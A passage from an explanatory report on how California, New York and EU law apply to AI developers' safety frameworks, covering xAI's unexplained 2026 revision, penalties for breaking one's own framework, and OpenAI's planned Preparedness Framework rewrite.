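xAI's revision of June 2026 is harder to reconcile with the law. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened a commitment, and found no account of them anywhere. California's duty to publish a justification was already in force. This does not prove a violation, because xAI may have published its reasons somewhere Zhu did not find, but it is a question that a regulator could reasonably put to the company.

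It may also matter which document the law treats as a developer's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework separate from their better-known policy. If the legal duty covers only the compliance framework, a company could revise its better-known policy without having to justify the change. Anthropic publishes a change log for its compliance framework, but Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that hosts the framework, so readers could not check the log against them.

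### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

A developer can now face a fine for not following its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Europe, developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so a signatory that ignored its framework could have trouble proving its compliance. The Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

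These penalties make a voluntary promise more like an obligation, but only while the promise remains in the framework. A company that expects to miss one of its requirements can change the requirement first and publish its reasons. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with what a leading developer might lose by delaying a model for several months.

The penalties may even discourage firm promises. A regulator can establish whether a company kept a promise that it "will" have outside experts test its safeguards, but can hardly find a breach if the company wrote only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found wording like "may" in most frameworks at the points that matter most, including decisions to pause. A developer's lawyers now have a reason to prefer such wording, while public grades like those from Stelling and colleagues give the company some reason to avoid it.

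OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be an early test of these rules. California's law requires the company to publish only the new text and a justification. In its August post on the plan, OpenAI wrote that "it is important to be transparent about how our approach is changing". If it also publishes a redline, readers will be able to see whether and how it has changed the halt at Critical, the competitor clause and the footnote on fine-tuned models.
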